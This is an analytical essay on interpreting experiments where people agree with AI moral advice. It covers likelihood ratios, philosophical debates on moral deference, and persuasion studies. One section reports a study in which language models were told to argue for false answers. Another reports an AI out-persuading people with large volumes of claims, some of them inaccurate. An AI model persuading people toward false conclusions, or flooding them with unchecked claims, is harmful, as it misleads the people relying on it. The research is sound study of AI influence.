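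For most studies, it seems better to keep the one-sided argument, remove needlessly loaded words, and report leakage with the results. A balanced text is worth testing in an additional group, but that would measure something different, namely what people conclude when they have to compare the considerations without the AI's help.

### Reasons in the verdict-only condition

The verdict-only condition has the opposite problem, because people who read only a recommendation may think of their own reasons for it, as they easily could in the laptop case. If the reasons-only and verdict-only groups agree with the AI equally often, both groups may have weighed the same reasons.

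A partial check is to ask participants to list the thoughts they had while deciding. Coders who don't know each person's condition can then sort the thoughts into reasons for the internet sale, reasons for the uncle and remarks about the AI, such as "it probably knows what laptops sell for". Suppose 30 percent of the no-advice group list a reason for the internet sale, compared with 55 percent of the verdict-only group. Then the bare verdict has apparently led some people to think of reasons. If the two groups list such reasons equally often, but the verdict-only group favours the internet sale much more, deference becomes a better explanation.

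These lists are hard to interpret because people may copy the AI's answer first and invent reasons for it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had the same difficulty because they asked about arguing back only after measuring people's attitudes, so they could not establish that it caused the smaller change. Asking for thoughts before the judgment solves the timing problem, but it prompts participants to look for reasons they might never have considered. Researchers can measure how much listing thoughts changes the answers by having a random half of participants do it before they judge.

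Another group could receive the same bare recommendation with a notice that a computer chose at random which sale the AI would recommend. A random recommendation is no evidence about what the seller should do, but it still draws attention to the internet sale and may prompt people to think of reasons for it. If the random recommendation raises agreement by 12 points and an ordinary verdict raises it by 20, about 8 points seem to depend on believing that the AI reached the verdict itself. That estimate would be too low if some people defer to the random recommendation anyway, as the Castro experiment suggests they might, and too high if people look harder for reasons when they think the AI reached the verdict itself.

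## What does it show when people agree only after seeing the verdict?

Verdict-dependent agreement is agreement that appears when people see the AI's verdict but not when they see only its reasons. The weak-reasons example had plenty of it, since the reasons alone raised agreement only from 40 to 45 percent, while the bare recommendation raised it to 62 percent. Suppose the researchers have ruled out other explanations, such as people thinking up their own reasons, and most of the extra people who agreed after seeing the recommendation were deferring. Does the 62 percent give an outsider any reason to think the seller should take the $300?

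### How much agreement is worth

Agreement is evidence for a verdict only if people are more likely to agree when the verdict is right than when it is wrong. If a friend loves every film she sees, her loving last night's film is no evidence that it was good.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a person's agreement supports the verdict. It is the probability that the person agrees if the verdict is right, divided by the probability that they agree if it is wrong. When someone agrees, we multiply the odds that the verdict is right by this ratio. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

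Let d be the share of people who always follow the AI. Everyone else judges the case for themselves, and agrees with the AI with probability s if its verdict is right and f if its verdict is wrong. For a person picked at random,

likelihood ratio = (d + (1 − d)s) / (d + (1 − d)f).

Suppose s is 0.7 and f is 0.4, so people who think for themselves are moderately good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. If half of people are followers, 50 out of every hundred agree regardless. Of the other 50, 35 agree if the verdict is right and 20 if it is wrong. In total, 85 agree with a right verdict and 70 with a wrong one, a ratio of 1.21. The last column of the table shows how confident someone who started at 50 percent should be that the verdict is right after learning that one randomly chosen person agrees.

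| Share who always follow (d) | Agree if the verdict is right | Agree if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the verdict, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 70% | 1.21 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 94% | 1.03 | 51% |

Lower rows of the table show more agreement, but that agreement is weaker evidence. Counting only how many people agree would make the bottom row look the most impressive, even though agreement there provides almost no evidence.

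Disagreement is equally strong evidence however many people are followers, because followers never disagree. With no followers, 30 percent of people reject a right verdict and 60 percent reject a wrong one. With 90 percent followers (the bottom row), the figures are 3 and 6 percent. In both cases, one dissenter halves the odds that the verdict is right. With 90 percent followers, it would take about 22 people who agree to offset one who doesn't.

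A large survey would solve the problem only if we already knew how many people are followers. With 10,000 answers, we could easily distinguish 97 percent agreement from 94. But if 80 percent of people are followers instead of 90, a right verdict also gets 94 percent agreement, so that result could mean the verdict is right or wrong.

Large numbers also help only if people judge independently. If ten people agree independently and none of them is a follower, their ratios multiply, and the odds rise by a factor of about 270. But suppose they all read the same text, which convinces either everybody or nobody, and the chance that it convinces everybody is 70 percent when the verdict is right and 40 percent when it is wrong. Then the agreement of a thousand readers has a ratio of 1.75, the same as the agreement of one. Real texts fall between these two cases. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*,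 considers someone who gets one answer to an arithmetic problem while 99 equally good calculators get another. He argues that she should become extremely confident in the majority's answer, but this assumes that the 99 worked it out separately. If they had all copied it from one AI, their agreement would be no more evidence than the AI's answer alone.

### What reversed verdicts reveal

Nobody can measure s and f directly for moral questions, because that would require sorting verdicts into right and wrong ones. Reversed conditions partly avoid this problem. If the AI tells one group that pushing the stranger off the bridge is right and tells another group that it isn't, one group has received the right verdict, assuming the question has an answer. We don't need to know which group that is if both agree with their advice equally often, because people are then agreeing with the right verdict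 as often as with the wrong one.

In the footbridge experiment, Krügel and colleagues showed some people ChatGPT's advice without an argument. When it advised pushing, 77 percent judged that pushing was right. When it advised against pushing, 23 percent did, so 77 percent again agreed with ChatGPT. People were equally likely to agree whether the advice was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1. When the advice included an argument, 70 percent agreed with the advice to push and 73 percent with the advice not to. The ratio is then 0.96 if pushing is right and 1.04 if it is wrong, but the groups were too small to distinguish either figure from 1.

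We can also use the two bare verdicts to estimate the share of followers. Let p be the share of non-followers who favour pushing. Then

d + (1 − d)p = 0.77 and d + (1 − d)(1 − p) = 0.77,

which gives d = 0.54 and p = 0.5. So 54 percent followed the AI and the rest split evenly. The even split is suspicious, since most people in other surveys reject pushing. Perhaps more people will follow advice to push than advice not to, which the model does not allow for. The exclusion of participants who misremembered the advice may also have raised agreement, and by different amounts in the two groups. The estimate of 54 percent is therefore rough, and the exact match between the two 77s may owe something to luck.

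Suppose instead that 80 percent of the non-followers had opposed pushing. Agreement would then have been about 91 percent with the advice not to push and 63 percent with the advice to push. The ratio would be 1.44 if pushing is wrong and 0.70 if it is right. Unequal agreement would show that some people had a view of their own, but not that their view was correct. A no-advice group would have shown this more simply.

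Even if the ratio for the footbridge is 1, people may still reject an AI's absurd verdicts. Elga would believe his weather forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Participants in the laptop study seem to have reacted similarly to the fortune-telling squirrels. If followers reject absurd verdicts, their agreement carries some information. For example, if a tenth of wrong verdicts are absurd and no right ones are, a follower's agreement has a ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. But this does not help with dilemmas in which both options are respectable, which are the ones people are likely to want advice on.

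The footbridge data therefore imply that participants' agreement with ChatGPT's bare verdict adds no support to it. The verdict could still be right, just as $45 is still 15 percent of $300 after a hundred people copy that answer from an AI. It could also still be useful evidence. If the AI is a good judge, its verdict is a reason to believe what it recommends, but someone who already knows the verdict learns nothing more from hearing that people who deferred to it agree.

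### More information or better judgment

Whether it is reasonable for people to follow the AI's verdict depends on what the AI is good at. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes mistakes people make because they lack information from mistakes they make in using the information they have. An adviser can help with either kind of mistake.

Elga's forecaster helps with both. When she puts the chance of rain at 60 percent, so does he, because he assumes that she has all his information about the weather and more, and that she responds to it properly. The two can come apart. If she is dead drunk, she may have excellent information and draw silly conclusions from it. If he has secretly been seeding the clouds, her judgment may be perfect, but she lacks a crucial fact. Her 5 percent chance of rain is then too low, and he should believe what she would believe if she knew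 about the seeding. Elga says that someone who defers in this way treats the adviser as a "guru", and he writes the rule as

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X).

Here P stands for the person's own probabilities, P′ for the adviser's, H for the claim in question and X for whatever the person knows that the adviser doesn't. In the laptop case, H might be that the seller should sell online, and X might be that the uncle has already turned down another laptop. A seller who fully trusts the AI's judgment should adopt the recommendation it would give if it knew X, rather than the one it gave without knowing X. With a chatbot, she can get that recommendation by typing in X.

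Elga thinks that such complete deference is almost never appropriate, partly because of the eggplant example and partly because nobody can be certain they have picked a good adviser. Partial deference is much more common.

In the nutrition quiz, the Meal Assistant gave participants information they lacked. Once they had read that avocados are a significant source of fat, they could find the right meal themselves. In the laptop case, participants already know about the promise, the uncle and both prices. Any advantage the AI has over them is mostly in judging how much each of these matters, and they don't gain that ability by reading a list of considerations.

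### Right verdicts that readers can't reach

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a reasons-only condition to test a verdict. Suppose an AI gets 90 percent of hard dilemmas right, people who have read all its considerations get 60 percent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 dilemmas, a typical reader will disagree with the AI 42 times. The AI will be right in 36 of those disagreements and the reader in 6. A reader who took every disagreement as proof that the AI was wrong would be mistaken six times out of seven.

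Now suppose a coin toss picks the verdicts, a fluent writer supplies the considerations, and readers judge as well as before. Out of 100 cases, a typical reader will disagree with the coin in 50 and be right in 30 of those. An excellent moral adviser would therefore fail the reasons-only test almost as often as a coin, in 42 cases out of 100 compared with 50.

The disagreement is still evidence against the verdict. In this example, readers reject 40 percent of right verdicts and 60 percent of wrong ones, so each rejection reduces the odds that the verdict is right by a third. For the good AI, the odds fall from 9:1 to 6:1, which means the verdict is still probably right.

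But whenever people read a bad AI's reasons and remain unconvinced, its defenders can say the same thing, that it weighs the reasons better than people do. The disagreements alone don't show whether this is true. Elga makes the point with two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If one of them were entitled to be 70 percent confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after enough disagreements she could conclude that she was much the better judge. That would be absurd, since all she has done is compare her answers with her friend's. Likewise, people can't find out whether an AI is a better or worse judge than they are just by comparing their answers with its answers.

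Some verdicts are so strange that the AI's superior judgment is a poor reason to accept them. Elga discusses David Christensen's example of two people who split the bill for a modest dinner, where one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280. Even if they are equally good at arithmetic, the first person should trust her own answer, because she could have said in advance that an answer that seemed insane to her would probably be wrong. The same reasoning would apply if an AI recommended that the seller smash the laptop so that nobody could feel cheated, but it hardly applies to a choice between an uncle and $100.

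The AI might put its weighing into words, for example by adding that a promise counts for less when the other person has not yet relied on it. A reader who sees why can then reach the verdict herself, and the problem disappears. But she may accept the claim only because the AI wrote it. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, discuss people who take someone's word about moral reasons as well as about which actions are wrong. They report an objection from Tobias Steinig, who thinks that anyone who passes on reasons is arguing or instructing rather than testifying. Either way, a reader who takes the AI's word for how much a promise counts has deferred on the part of the question that decides the verdict. If researchers put such weights into the reasons-only text, more readers may reach the AI's verdict, but some of them will do so by deferring.

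### Does the verdict matter once someone has the reasons?

Someone in the combined condition sees both the AI's considerations and its verdict. If the AI based its verdict on those considerations, counting both may mean counting the same evidence twice.

Philosophers discuss this in terms of "screening off". Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, gives the example of a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they suggest the suspect was there. If the detective already knows the suspect was there when the crime took place, the fingerprints add nothing, so the suspect's presence screens them off. In general, C screens off B as evidence for A if B supports A by itself but makes no difference to someone who already knows C.

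Weatherson asks how this works for a person's own judgment and the evidence behind it, and the same options exist for an AI's verdict:

- The considerations screen off the verdict. Someone who has read them all should ignore what the AI concluded. In the weak-reasons example, the 19 points that the verdict added to the reasons would then be a mistake.
- The verdict screens off the considerations. Someone who knows what the AI concluded has no further use for its reasons, and it would be quite sensible that adding reasons to the verdict raised agreement only from 62 to 64 percent.
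- Neither screens off the other, and both count.

For a perfect judge, the considerations would screen off the verdict. She could see exactly how strongly they favour the internet sale, so she would learn nothing from anyone else's opinion of them. Ordinary readers can only estimate this. The AI's verdict is another estimate based on the same considerations, and readers should use it if it is any good. A reader might favour the uncle, knowing that she gets 60 percent of hard dilemmas right and the AI gets 90 percent right. If the AI chooses the internet, she should be 86 percent confident that it is right, even though she has read every consideration. In a talk on this question, Lasonen Aarnio says that the idea that shared evidence always screens off another person's opinion has not been very popular lately.

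The claim that the verdict screens off the considerations is more controversial. Elga thinks people who disagree should set aside their own reasoning about the disputed case and ask who would be more likely to get such a case right. On this view, if a reader thinks the AI is exactly as good a judge as she is, and they disagree about the laptop, she should think they are equally likely to be right. Weatherson argues that this makes sense only if judgments screen off evidence, and he thinks they don't. On his view, the two judgments may cancel out, but the considerations remain. If they really favour the uncle, she can keep favouring him, though perhaps more tentatively.

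One reply is that the AI's disagreement cancels her judgment and also gives her a reason to doubt that the considerations support the uncle at all. Weatherson answers that such a doubt does not always destroy the original belief. A student can reasonably infer that something is true from the fact that it is not untrue, even after a talented but mistaken logician has lectured against that inference. The student may no longer be able to justify the inference, but it is so basic that she doesn't need to.

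Seeing that a promise outweighs $100 may be equally basic, but people often misjudge promises when they want the money. Weatherson also discusses another of Christensen's cases, in which someone solves a simple logic puzzle and then hears that she has taken a drug that makes most people worse at logic. Christensen thinks she now has evidence against her answer, even if her reasoning was flawless. The prospect of an extra $100 could affect a seller much as the drug does. Weatherson's answer works only for readers who weighed the considerations correctly, and Elga's advice seems more useful to someone who doesn't know whether she did.

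Researchers therefore can't conclude that people were irrational just because the verdict changed their judgment after they had read the reasons. People should shift toward the verdict if the AI is a much better judge than they are, but not if it is no better than chance, and the experiment looks the same in both cases.

### Is there something wrong with moral deference?

Many philosophers object to moral deference even when it leads people to the right answer. Landes and colleagues say it seems odd to believe that eating meat is immoral solely because a best friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so.

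Hills objects that the person who defers lacks understanding. Someone who takes the AI's word and sells the laptop online may know that this is right, but she can't explain why, and she won't know what to do if the uncle has already turned down another laptop. Hills concludes that adults usually have good reason not to take moral claims on trust, even from experts, although she allows that there are probably exceptions.

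But the value of understanding may show only that people should not stop at the verdict. Accepting the verdict doesn't remove any understanding they had, and knowing the answer may make it easier to work out the explanation. The nutrition quiz partly supports each side. People learned well from an explanation that came with feedback on their answers, but not from one that came with the AI's recommendation. The objection may also rule out trusting moral intuitions. A person who feels that the seller should keep the promise, but can't say why, lacks understanding too, yet few people would tell her not to trust her intuition.

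Howell's objection concerns character. A good person's moral beliefs are correct and also fit with what she cares about and notices, and a belief she got from an app may have no connection to those things. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* describes a related complaint, that an action has less moral worth if the person does it only because somebody told her it was right. The seller who keeps the promise because an AI recommended it has done right by the uncle, but we would think better of her if she had kept it because she had promised.

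According to *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, however, deference gives people true moral beliefs, which are good to have and help them become virtuous and understand morality. Children presumably start by deferring. Deference also seems appropriate in etiquette and logic, so the problem with moral deference can't be that people should never defer about how to behave or think.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that relying on others for moral beliefs is no more problematic than relying on them for other beliefs. For example, the seller stands to gain $100 and may suspect that this is affecting her judgment. It seems responsible for her to ask somebody who won't get the money and accept the answer.

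Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*. He agrees there is something fishy about deferring, but argues that people have a moral duty to minimize their risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal. Deferring to a moral expert can therefore be admirable and is sometimes required. Suppose the seller would choose wrongly 40 percent of the time on her own and 10 percent of the time if she followed an expert. If she insists on deciding for herself because it is good for her character, the uncle bears much of the extra risk. This argument is hard to answer when the adviser really is an expert and the stakes for other people are high.

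Hills's and Howell's objections are about the person who defers. If they are right, a seller who follows the AI is missing something, but the AI's verdict may still be correct. Enoch's argument, by contrast, works only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the person asking. Yet even if everyone ought to follow the AI, and did, their agreement would not be further evidence for its verdict, because they would be just as likely to agree if it were wrong (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1).

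Another objection to deferring concerns both the person who defers and whether people reach the right answer. Landes and colleagues cite Iskra Fileva's argument that deferring limits what people contribute to their moral community. If 90 percent of people follow the AI, only the other 10 percent can reveal its mistakes.

A person can also defer reasonably and end up with a false belief. Weatherson describes Frances, who rightly believes that it is permissible to lie to prevent a serious wrong. She then takes courses from brilliant Kantian professors who argue that lying is wrong, and she can't match their arguments. Later, a man with an axe comes to her door and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks Frances should lie, but should also believe that lying is wrong, because she has excellent expert testimony and nothing strong enough to set against it. If he is right, showing that people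 were reasonable to accept a verdict does not show that the verdict is true.

### What credentials would an AI need?

Landes and colleagues consider deference particularly inappropriate when the adviser is a language model, because it produces advice without any concern for truth. People therefore lack one reason for trusting it that they may have with a human adviser, but its advice could still be reliable. A kitchen scale has no concern for truth either, and people trust it because they can check it with a one-kilogram bag of sugar. It is harder to find something to check moral advice against.

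Elga's view implies that people must rate an adviser without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed case. This is easy for a calculation like 5,243,324 × 922, where they can look at the adviser's training and past results. It is much harder for abortion. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Ann doesn't need to think about abortion to doubt Beth's judgment on it, because she already thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. If Ann set aside her views on these issues too, she would have no basis for judging Beth.

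The same would happen with an AI. If Ann and Beth tested it on questions related to abortion, one might find it wise and the other hopeless, and each would be applying her own standards correctly. Howell suggests checking an adviser on questions you can judge for yourself. That is more likely to work in the laptop case, because people who disagree about politics still agree about many cases involving promises.

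Researchers can check an AI's consistency without knowing the right answers. ChatGPT clearly failed this test in 2022, when it gave opposite answers to reworded versions of the trolley question. Krügel and colleagues compare following such advice to tossing "a potentially unfair coin", and add that ChatGPT later recognized the dilemma and stopped recommending either option. An AI that gives each answer half the time is right half the time, whatever the right answer is. But consistency isn't enough, since an AI that always took the selfish side would be perfectly consistent. Researchers can also check its factual predictions, such as whether uncles in this position do tend to understand, but accurate predictions would show only that it is well informed, not that it weighs moral considerations well.

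Training is another possible credential. Bach reports in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...* that experts generally outperform novices in fields such as meteorology, livestock judging and chess, but not in long-term political forecasting or financial advice. Studies of expertise attribute this difference to the direct feedback people get while training in the first group of fields. Some philosophers infer that philosophical expertise is doubtful, but Bach disputes this. An AI's developers can give it far more feedback on moral questions than any philosopher gets, but that feedback is about which answers people approve of. It could make an AI very good at predicting approval without making it any better at ethics.

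A more direct test of superior weighing would be to record the AI's verdicts on about fifty hard dilemmas and keep them secret. People would judge each dilemma immediately, and again after several weeks of discussion without any AI. If people who first disagreed with the hidden verdicts switched to agreeing much more often than people who first agreed switched to disagreeing, the verdicts would have predicted where careful thought leads. This assumes that people judge better after long discussion, and the test can't distinguish an AI that recognizes moral truths early from one that is good at predicting where opinion is heading. But it would be better evidence than agreement from any number of people who had already been told the AI's answer.

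Good credentials would make it more reasonable to follow an AI, but they would make its followers' agreement informative only if people followed AIs with good credentials and ignored the others. The experiment with AdviceAI gives little reason to expect this, since a useless record did not make its moral advice less persuasive.

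## Does agreement reached from reasons alone show that the verdict is sound?

People who see only the AI's reasons can't simply copy its verdict. If they reach the same verdict, their agreement seems to be better evidence that the verdict is sound than the agreement of people who follow whatever the AI recommends. But the AI still influences which considerations they think about, and this influence may be enough to produce a majority for either side.

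### Two majorities from one dilemma

Suppose 40 percent of people would, without any advice, sell the laptop online. One group reads that $300 is a fair market price, that the extra $100 could pay for a course, and that the uncle will probably understand, and 60 percent of them favour selling online. Another group reads that the uncle trusts the seller, that people of integrity keep promises even when it costs them money, and that keeping one's word is satisfying, and 80 percent of them favour selling to the uncle.

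Each text moved people by 20 points and has majority support. Neither group saw a verdict, and everyone may have thought hard about what they read. But if the seller's question has a right answer, one of the majorities is wrong. Researchers who tested only the first text would have found that most people accept the AI's conclusion because of its reasons, and could easily have taken this as support for the internet sale. The example is invented, but GPT-4o's advice did move people towards whichever side it supported.

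Both texts could be entirely true. A reader could accept all six considerations and still be swayed by the three she read, because those are the ones on her mind. This effect is probably limited in the laptop case, where everyone already knows about the promise. It could be much larger in a medical dilemma, where most readers don't know which facts matter and wouldn't notice that one was missing. The AI may also get facts wrong. If the uncle would be furious, people who counted on him to understand have been misled, even though they weighed the reasons properly.

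Restricting the AI to values that the reader already holds would not solve the problem. The experiment on choosing AI advisers in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) included replies that used the same value to support opposite verdicts. In one dilemma, a parent asks whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. An adviser who appeals to caring for the children can recommend family time, because being present is how parents care for them, or the promotion, because the money will help care for them in the long run.

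### Are true answers easier to argue for?

Agreement reached from reasons alone would still be good evidence that a verdict is sound if people found arguments for right answers more convincing than arguments for wrong ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this on questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, all of which had answer keys.

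Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. After each discussion, they answered the question again. The table shows how often people who had started out disagreeing with the AI adopted its answer. It pools conversations from four experiments, leaving out those in which the AI's earlier record could have distorted the comparison. The last column gives the likelihood ratio from the previous section, which is the success rate for true answers divided by the rate for false ones.

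| | AI argued for the true answer | AI argued for the false answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 82% | 60% | 1.37 |
| Final conversation | 81% | 78% | 1.04 |

People seemed to become worse at resisting false arguments as they got used to the AI, but this may be partly because the questions changed. The first conversation was about a question the participant had answered confidently. In two of the three experiments that supplied the final conversations, the last question was one the participant had been especially unsure about, with average confidence just over 20 percent.

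Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90 percent confident in their original answer, but only about 1 point among people who were 50 percent confident. Most of the advantage came from people who were confidently right and refused to accept a false answer. But people who ask for advice about a dilemma are usually unsure what to do, and true answers had almost no advantage among unsure people.

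The results give some support to the idea that reasons are better than bare verdicts at leading people to the truth. In one experiment, some participants saw only a line stating which answer was correct. In the early rounds, among those who never learned the right answers, 25 percent adopted the AI's answer when it was true and 32 percent when it was false. Among those who had a conversation with the AI, the figures were 81 and 48 percent. However, each participant's adviser was either always right or always wrong in these rounds, so growing trust or distrust may explain part of the gap. The conversations also included the AI's verdict, so they tested reasons and verdicts together.

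Jones and colleagues point out that true answers may have had an advantage simply because language models are more persuasive when they argue for what they would say anyway. Over the whole project, the AI conceded in 8 percent of conversations when arguing for a false answer and only once in 1,467 conversations when arguing for a true one. In one problem, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the AI sometimes had to argue that it would reach half of its day-10 size on day 5, when the right answer is day 9. It conceded in 54 percent of those conversations. If models do argue better for the side they already favour, a moral argument that persuades people unusually well may only show which side the developers trained the AI to favour.

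True answers may also be slightly easier to argue for. Some participants had human advisers, who succeeded 65 percent of the time with true answers and 33 percent with false ones. When arguing for a true answer, these advisers did about equally well whether or not they had originally got the question right. But anyone can use arithmetic to catch a wrong answer about sourdough, whereas a wrong verdict about the laptop might not contradict anything the reader knows. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how well their results would generalize to ethics.

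Moral questions also come without feedback. When participants never learned the right answers, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89 percent of those it disagreed with in the final conversation, compared with 90 percent for an AI that had been right every time. People who discuss five dilemmas with an AI can't learn the right answers either, because nobody can tell them what they are.

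### Persuasion by volume

Policy questions are closer to ethics because they involve values as well as facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid time to prepare. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

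The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent.

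Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why the number of claims mattered. Each claim may persuade people a little more, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case without following any of them. That would be closer to deference than to weighing reasons, and it would not require a stated verdict. The researchers also did not isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the limits made the AI's messages shorter and slower too.

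People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Absurd reasons backfired in the laptop study, so people do reject some bad arguments, but plausible falsehoods are much harder to spot than absurd ones.

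Researchers could test whether the number of considerations affects agreement in the laptop case by giving one group the AI's three best considerations and another group the same three plus nine true but trivial ones, such as that the internet buyer lives closer to a post office. If more people agree after reading the longer list, but hardly any of its readers think the extra items are important, people are probably treating its length as a sign of a strong case.

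### Finding out what people understood

A person who agrees after reading an AI's reasons may have grasped an argument, picked up a slogan, or formed a vague impression that one side is stronger. She may give the same answer about the laptop in all three cases. A transfer test, in which she judges a new case on her own, can help tell them apart.

*Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks* (Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues, 2014) shows what such a test can detect. The study used problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5. The study had 100 participants with an average age of just under 20, according to the University of Oregon's *Brain Drain*. When participants who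 had answered wrongly saw their peers' correct answers, they recognized and adopted them, but they went back to answering intuitively on later problems of a similar kind. Anyone who had looked only at the original problems would have concluded that good reasoning was spreading through the group, although participants were only picking up each other's answers.

Participants in that experiment saw answers without explanations, so it is more a warning about agreement based on verdicts alone than about agreement based on reasons. In the nutrition quiz, people who saw only explanations did learn to judge new meals. Seeing other people's answers doesn't always prevent learning. Derex and Boyd (2018), in *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, found that information from others both helped and hurt people's chances of working out a general rule.

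Suppose the AI's main reason in the laptop case is that a promise counts for less when the other person has not yet relied on it. Participants later read about a woman who agrees to rent her parking space to a colleague for $80 a month, and then a stranger offers her $120. In one version, the colleague still has her old parking space, so the AI's reason applies. In the other, the colleague has given up her old space because of the promise, so the reason no longer applies. The table uses invented numbers to show what we might expect from people who learned different things.

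| What people learned from the AI | Would sell the laptop online | Would take the $120 if the colleague has her old space | Would take the $120 if she has given it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no advice) | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| The answer to the laptop case | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| "Take the better offer" | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| The reason about reliance | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Without the last column, people who learned to take the better offer would look just like people who learned the AI's reason. Each participant should see only one version of the parking case, because anyone who sees both will notice the change and may guess that it is supposed to matter.

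Failures are harder to identify in ethics. The bat and ball problem has the same structure whatever the objects are, but a participant may think that a promise to an uncle differs from a promise to a colleague, and she may be right. Transfer also shows only that she can apply the reason, not that the reason is good. Someone who had learned that promises to relatives don't count could apply that rule perfectly to a hundred new cases.

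Researchers can also ask participants to explain the AI's argument to a friend in their own words. Someone who writes that "it made some good points about money" has probably not understood much. But this test favours articulate people, and a person can summarise an argument well even if it did not affect her decision. The test works best when researchers also change the case and ask participants whether the argument still holds and why.

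Asking people for the best objection tests whether they can think of a consideration the AI left out, which asking for a summary can't do. A person who has read only the case for the internet sale should still be able to say what is wrong with breaking the promise. Researchers could show her objection to people who favour the uncle, ask whether it is what they would have said, and then ask her to judge the laptop case again. If a third of the people who agreed with the AI change their minds after writing down one objection, their agreement depended on not having thought of it. If people keep their view and can explain why the objection fails, their agreement is better evidence that the verdict is sound, because they have considered a reason against it that the AI didn't give them.

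A delayed retest shows whether agreement lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4. The AI kept about 14 percent of its effect, compared with 5 percent for the human persuaders, although its effect might have been expected to fade faster. Attitudes tend to fade faster when people have not thought about them thoroughly, and the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to think of counterarguments. Fading is hard to interpret, because people also forget good arguments, and over ten months they may hear good ones for the other side. Lasting agreement is ambiguous too, since someone can remember for years that the seller should take the $300 without knowing why. A retest is more informative if people are also given a new case and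 asked for their reasons.

### When people agree for different reasons

Some people will reach the AI's verdict for their own reasons. Suppose the AI argues for the internet sale on the grounds that the uncle has not yet relied on the promise. One reader accepts this argument. Another finds it unconvincing but supports the sale because they think the uncle took advantage of the seller by offering so little. Only the first reader shares the AI's reason, and the two would probably disagree about the sale if the uncle had already turned down another laptop.

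When people reach the same verdict for different reasons, their agreement can be better evidence that the verdict is right, because they are less likely to share a mistake. But the reasons have to be compatible. If one person favours the internet sale because the uncle is rich and can easily buy another laptop, and another favours it because he is poor and shouldn't be spending $200, at least one of them is wrong about the uncle, and their agreement is partly luck.

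In studies of AI advice, then, the people whose agreement most strongly supports the verdict may be those who reached it without the AI's help, and they would be just as useful in the no-advice group. Researchers should therefore ask for people's reasons and count separately those who give the AI's reason, those who give another compatible reason, and those whose reasons conflict. Only people who give the AI's reason are evidence that its argument persuaded anyone, and even they may have thought of that reason themselves.

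Park and colleagues found that people choosing an adviser consider more than whether they agree with its verdicts. The researchers gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and used the answers to infer which option each person should favour in eight everyday dilemmas. The participants then read replies from three AI advisers and chose the one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

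| Adviser | Recommended the option that the person's values favoured | Argued from the person's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the reasons only | No | Yes | 40% |
| Shares both | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Shares the verdict only | Yes | No | 29% |

Participants most often chose the adviser that argued from their own values for the opposite verdict. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative based on what they care about. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire. A parent who values family above achievement might still want the promotion, so some participants may have chosen this adviser because they agreed with its verdict. The preference also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as handling an apology, without seeing what the advisers would recommend.

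The experiment measured which adviser people chose, not whether any of the replies changed their minds, so it can't show how often people who agree with an AI do so for its reasons. A study using the same materials could measure this if participants gave their own verdict and main reason before and after reading a single reply.

### Are they the AI's reasons?

Even if people understand the reasons an AI gives and accept its verdict because of them, the AI may have reached that verdict in some other way. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Of these, 33 had models justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, nearly always by having people rate it. None investigated whether the verdicts depended on the justifications.

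People who agree with an AI's justification are endorsing a text. If the text has little to do with how the AI decides, their agreement is no reason to trust the AI's next verdict. Human ratings of quality may not help much, since a long and fluent case can impress raters too.

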